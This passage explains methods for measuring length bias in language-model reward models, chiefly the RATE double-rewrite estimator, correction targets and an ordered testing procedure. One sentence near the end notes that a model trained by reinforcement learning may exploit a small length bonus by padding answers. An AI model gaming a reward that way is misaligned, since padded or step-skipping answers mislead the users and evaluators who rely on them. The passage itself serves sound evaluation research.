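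RATE rewrites each response twice and compares the two rewrites with each other. It makes a short response longer, then shorter again, and a long response shorter, then longer again. The estimate for each response is the score of the long rewrite minus the score of the short one, and RATE averages these differences over the dataset.

To see why this works, let A be the part of the score that depends on length and on content the rewriter leaves alone. Let e₀ be the part that comes from features such as the original's spelling and formatting, and let e₁ and e₂ be the same part for the first and second rewrites. For a short original, the two estimates are

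$$\text{one rewrite:}\quad A_{\text{long}} - A_{\text{short}} + e_1 - e_0$$

$$\text{two rewrites:}\quad A_{\text{long}} - A_{\text{short}} + e_1 - e_2$$

If the original has bad spelling, e₁ is higher than e₀, and a single rewrite overstates the effect of length on the score. Both rewrites have good spelling, so e₁ and e₂ cancel on average.

The proof that RATE gives the right answer on average relies on two main assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must follow the same distribution whichever way it changes the response, and their effect on the score must add to the effect of everything else. Reber and colleagues present these as sufficient conditions, not as a guarantee for real data.

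They illustrate the problem with film reviews and a feature that should have no effect on the score, whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to reviews that start with a vowel. One of these scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also fixed the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. Rewriting it again to start with a vowel left the score at −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate, which compares the original with the first rewrite, is that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The double-rewrite estimate, which compares the two rewrites, is correctly 0. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as they added more errors, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

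For length, they ran a similar check with a classifier that estimates whether a film review is positive, which should not respond to length. They selected reviews so that length and positive sentiment became increasingly correlated, until every long review was positive and every short one negative. The simple difference between the average scores of long and short reviews rose sharply, because more of the long reviews were positive. RATE's estimate stayed near zero throughout. The single-rewrite estimate was also close to zero but drifted downwards as the correlation increased.

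Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a dataset of Reddit answers to general questions, with scores from the reward model ArmoRM. One short answer about the controls of shooting games begins without capital letters and scores 0.117. A longer rewrite in polished prose scores 0.155, so the single-rewrite estimate is 0.038. Most of the improvement remains when GPT-4o shortens that rewrite, which then scores 0.147, so the double-rewrite estimate is only 0.007.

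The table gives the estimates calculated from all eight answers, four of them long and four short.

| Comparison | Estimated effect of length |
|---|---|
| Long originals minus short originals | 0.014 |
| One rewrite | 0.019 |
| Two rewrites | 0.002 |

The standard error of the double-rewrite estimate is about 0.003, so these eight answers provide no evidence that length affects the score. They don't rule out an effect either, because eight answers are far too few to measure a small one.

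On the full datasets, Reber and colleagues tested several leading reward models from RewardBench and again found much larger effects of length with the simple comparison than with RATE. They suggest that length bias may be mainly an artifact of simple comparisons. That is plausible for the models and texts they tested, but it can't be the whole explanation for every reward model, given how DeBERTa scored verbose mathematics solutions.

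The company NCSOFT trained a reward model partly to counter biases in FsfairX, including length. According to RATE, the improvement is smaller than the simple comparison indicates, and the new model may penalize complexity instead.

RATE's assumptions are harder to defend for length than for the first letter of a review. A rewriter has to add something to lengthen a response and remove something to shorten it. If GPT-4o adds useful facts whenever it lengthens a response, the estimate includes the value of those facts. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that different instructions produce different interventions, so using "more helpful" would measure a different effect from using "more helpful, with additional information". For length, RATE estimates the effect of the kind of text a particular model adds under a particular instruction.

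The second rewrite may also fail to restore the original length. One short ELI5 answer lists advantages of solid-state drives, beginning with "Smaller form factors available". Its second rewrite, which should have been short again, explains that the drives are smaller than hard disks and suit compact devices. If the two rewrites are closer in length than the original and the first rewrite, the estimate will shrink even if rewriting introduced no unintended changes. An evaluator should therefore report the average length of each rewrite and divide the score difference by the length difference.

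Separate estimates for long and short originals are also worth reporting, because if scores level off with length, lengthening a 50-word answer will change the score more than shortening a 500-word one. Reber and colleagues spent only roughly $60 to rewrite about 25,000 film reviews twice.

The same idea could improve the GSM8K test, which compares a sampled solution with a single rewrite. Shortening the verbose solution back to about 171 words would show how much of the lost accuracy comes from the rewriting itself. If accuracy for AllenAI-Llama-8B returned to 81.2%, the added text would be responsible for the loss, but if it stayed near 56%, the rewriter had probably damaged the solution.

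### Whether zero correlation is the right target

Some corrections aim for a correlation of zero between score and length. Suppose the score is the true quality q plus b points per token of length ℓ. The covariance of score and length is then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(r,\ell) = \operatorname{Cov}(q,\ell) + b\,\operatorname{Var}(\ell)$$

If better responses tend to be longer, the first term on the right is positive, and the total can be zero only if b is negative, meaning that the reward model penalizes length. If quality rises by an average of 0.2 points per 100 tokens, for example, the penalty must also be 0.2 points per 100 tokens. Of two equally good responses that differ by 300 tokens, the longer one would then score 0.6 points lower, which corresponds to a 35% chance of being preferred.

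Zhao and colleagues defend reducing the correlation even when it lowers accuracy on pairs in which people chose the longer response. They point out that ranking by length alone gets 100% of those pairs right. Lower accuracy on them can mean that the model has stopped using length as a shortcut, or that it now undervalues useful detail. Pairs of equal length and similar style help to tell these explanations apart, since a preference for length can't affect how the model ranks them.

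*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* reports results for FsfairX that show how the effect of a length correction depends on the test examples. The correction, from Huang and colleagues, subtracts the estimated trend of score with length. On RewardBench, it lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 93.5% when the longer response was correct and raised it from 77.9% to 86.0% when the shorter one was. Overall accuracy rose from 86.7% to 90.1%.

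After the correction, accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 88.4% to 59.6% on the Easy split, where the correct response has the more elaborate style, and rose from 49.8% to 80.1% on the Hard split, where the incorrect response does. The uncorrected model favored elaborate responses, and the corrected one favored plain responses by a smaller but still large margin. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%, so the average does not show this reversal. Subtracting a fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character shifted accuracy less, to 82.4% on Easy and 59.6% on Hard, and raised overall accuracy to 73.0%.

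The same paper proposes a different target, which is the scores two responses would get if they were equivalent in length and other surface features. Its neuron edits are meant to estimate those scores. Under this target, scores can still correlate positively with length if longer responses are better in other respects. But some neurons that track length may also respond to useful detail.

Another target is for the reward model to score the longer response higher about as often as people prefer it, for each type of prompt. This suits a developer who wants to predict preferences, but a model that meets the target will reproduce any irrational liking people have for length. Hu and colleagues also use human preferences as the standard when they argue against length-controlled win rates, which adjust a judge's verdicts for differences in length. The length-controlled rate for GPT-4's concise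 answers was 35.2%, while people preferred them only 10.8% of the time.

That criticism is partly unfair, because a length-controlled rate is meant to estimate preference between equally long answers. Hu and colleagues also had people compare the concise answers with reference answers in the same 200-word range, and the concise answers won 29.6% of the time. The detailed answers won 56.0% of the time against references of similar length, and their length-controlled rate was 54.1%. The length-controlled rates are much closer to these figures than to the original human preferences, so they estimate preference at equal length fairly well, though not perfectly.

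Zero is a sensible target for the effect of meaningless padding, and for the correlation in a test set designed so that quality doesn't vary with length. For ordinary responses, the right correlation is whatever an accurate judge of quality would produce, which can differ between sets of prompts. A practical reason to err on the low side in reinforcement learning is that a language model can add words more easily than correct information, so it may exploit even a small bonus for length. But a model trained with too large a length penalty can just as easily learn to leave out necessary steps.

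### Which tests to run, and in what order

The cheapest tests should come first, because they can rule out explanations before anyone pays for rewrites or human ratings.

1. Compute the within-prompt correlation on responses from a single language model. Where answers are checkable, compute it separately for correct and incorrect ones.
2. Repeat each response, or add irrelevant sentences from a fixed list, and score it again. No rewriting model is involved, so nothing else in the original text changes. A higher score is strong evidence of a fault.
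3. Rewrite the responses twice with instructions to change only the length. Read a sample of the rewrites, check that the facts are intact, and report the lengths of both versions.
4. Cross length with correctness, using concise and verbose versions of both right and wrong answers. Count how often a wrong answer outscores a right one in each combination.
5. Ask people to compare some of the same pairs without telling them which version is the rewrite. Their choices show whether a change in score matches a real change in quality.

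The second test can also fail to reveal a bias. Repetition is easy to recognize, so a reward model might penalize it and still reward plausible filler. The rewrites are therefore still needed even if the second test shows no bias.

When the correlation and the rewriting tests disagree, the rewriting tests are better evidence about the effect of length, if the rewrites preserved the content. The correlation still correctly describes how scores and lengths vary together in the responses measured. The table gives the most likely interpretation of each combination of results.

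| Correlation | Effect of added length | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Near zero | Longer responses differ in content, writer or prompt. A length penalty would take away deserved points. |
| Positive | Negative | The scores reward something that accompanies length, but wordiness lowers them. |
| Near zero | Positive | Long responses in the sample are worse in other ways, which hides a bonus for length. |
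| Positive | Positive | Length or the added content raises the score. Human ratings and tests with padding can help separate them. |

The third combination is the easiest to overlook, because a correlation near zero looks like success. A weak language model's longest responses may be repetitive or wrong, and their low scores can hide a bonus for length. If reinforcement learning then produces long responses without those faults, the bonus will show in the scores again.

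Two rewriting tests can also conflict. If a test with one rewrite shows an effect and a test with two rewrites doesn't, the likely cause is that the rewriter made unintended changes or that the second rewrite failed to restore the length. If detailed rewrites raise the score and padded ones lower it, the reward model is responding to content, though it may still score detail more highly than people would. If the effect is negative for mathematics and positive for open questions, the evaluator should report the two results separately and use the one that matches the intended task, because an average would describe neither.
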